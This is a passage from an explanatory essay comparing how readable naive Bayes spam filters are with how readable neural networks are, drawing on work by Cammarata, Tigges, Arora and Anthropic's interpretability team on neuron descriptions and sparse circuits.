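A person can read the parts of a naive Bayes model, but nobody can survey the whole. If Cammarata is right, the same may be true of neural networks. Even the reading times are similar. Reading a one-second description of each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would take 85 hours, compared with 52 hours for the tokens in Graham's second filter. Nobody has audited Graham's tokens by Cammarata's standard, and "offers", which has different uses, might well count as polysemantic.

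Someone who has read Graham's table has read the whole model, but a list of a neural network's neurons leaves out the connections between them. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, and reading them at one per second would take about 48 years. The connections matter because neurons affect one another. In Graham's filter, "Madam" adds 4.6 to the log-odds that a message is spam whenever it is among the fifteen tokens that count. The neuron that adds "John" to the running total also contributes a definite quantity, but later neurons may strengthen it, cancel it or use it for something else. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata has stopped thinking of neurons as nouns and now asks what a neuron lets through, comparing neurons to control flow, the part of a program that determines which instructions run next.

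The two kinds of model also differ in how people know what their parts mean. The entry for "madam" is an estimate of a probability because Graham wrote a formula that calculates one. Nobody defined the *Titanic* neuron, so its description is a hypothesis that experiments can support or refute, and it may miss what the neuron does in untested situations. In Lipton's terms, the description is a post-hoc explanation of a part, though a much better tested one than most. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries a complete picture will be hard to guarantee. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with a neuron for socks.

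Individual predictions are also harder to follow in neural networks. Graham's filter uses only fifteen numbers per message. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92% of the activations they tested raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, by only 2.9%. That still left 320 neurons in a layer for each word or piece of a word. A pseudonymous blog post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. If this trend continues, individual predictions could become harder to work through even as single neurons become easier to read.

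Narrow questions about a neural network may be more manageable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control one grammatical behaviour. A person could read descriptions of 100 neurons in an evening and would then know roughly which parts were involved. They couldn't add up the descriptions to get the output, though, as they can with the fifteen contributions in Graham's spam filter.

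Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding whole networks. He argues that this may be easier than understanding selected parts, because each neuron one understands limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a jigsaw puzzle. This could work for a network but not for naive Bayes, where you can't infer anything about the entry for "republic" from the entry for "madam". He calls the idea that this effect might be most of what researchers need "highly speculative", and nobody has yet understood an entire large language model this way.

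Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the groups best placed to fully understand neural networks, has changed its focus. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards problems that affect safety now, such as finding out why a model misbehaved in a particular incident. An investigation like that can succeed without a full understanding of the network. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, so the change isn't evidence that full understanding is impossible.
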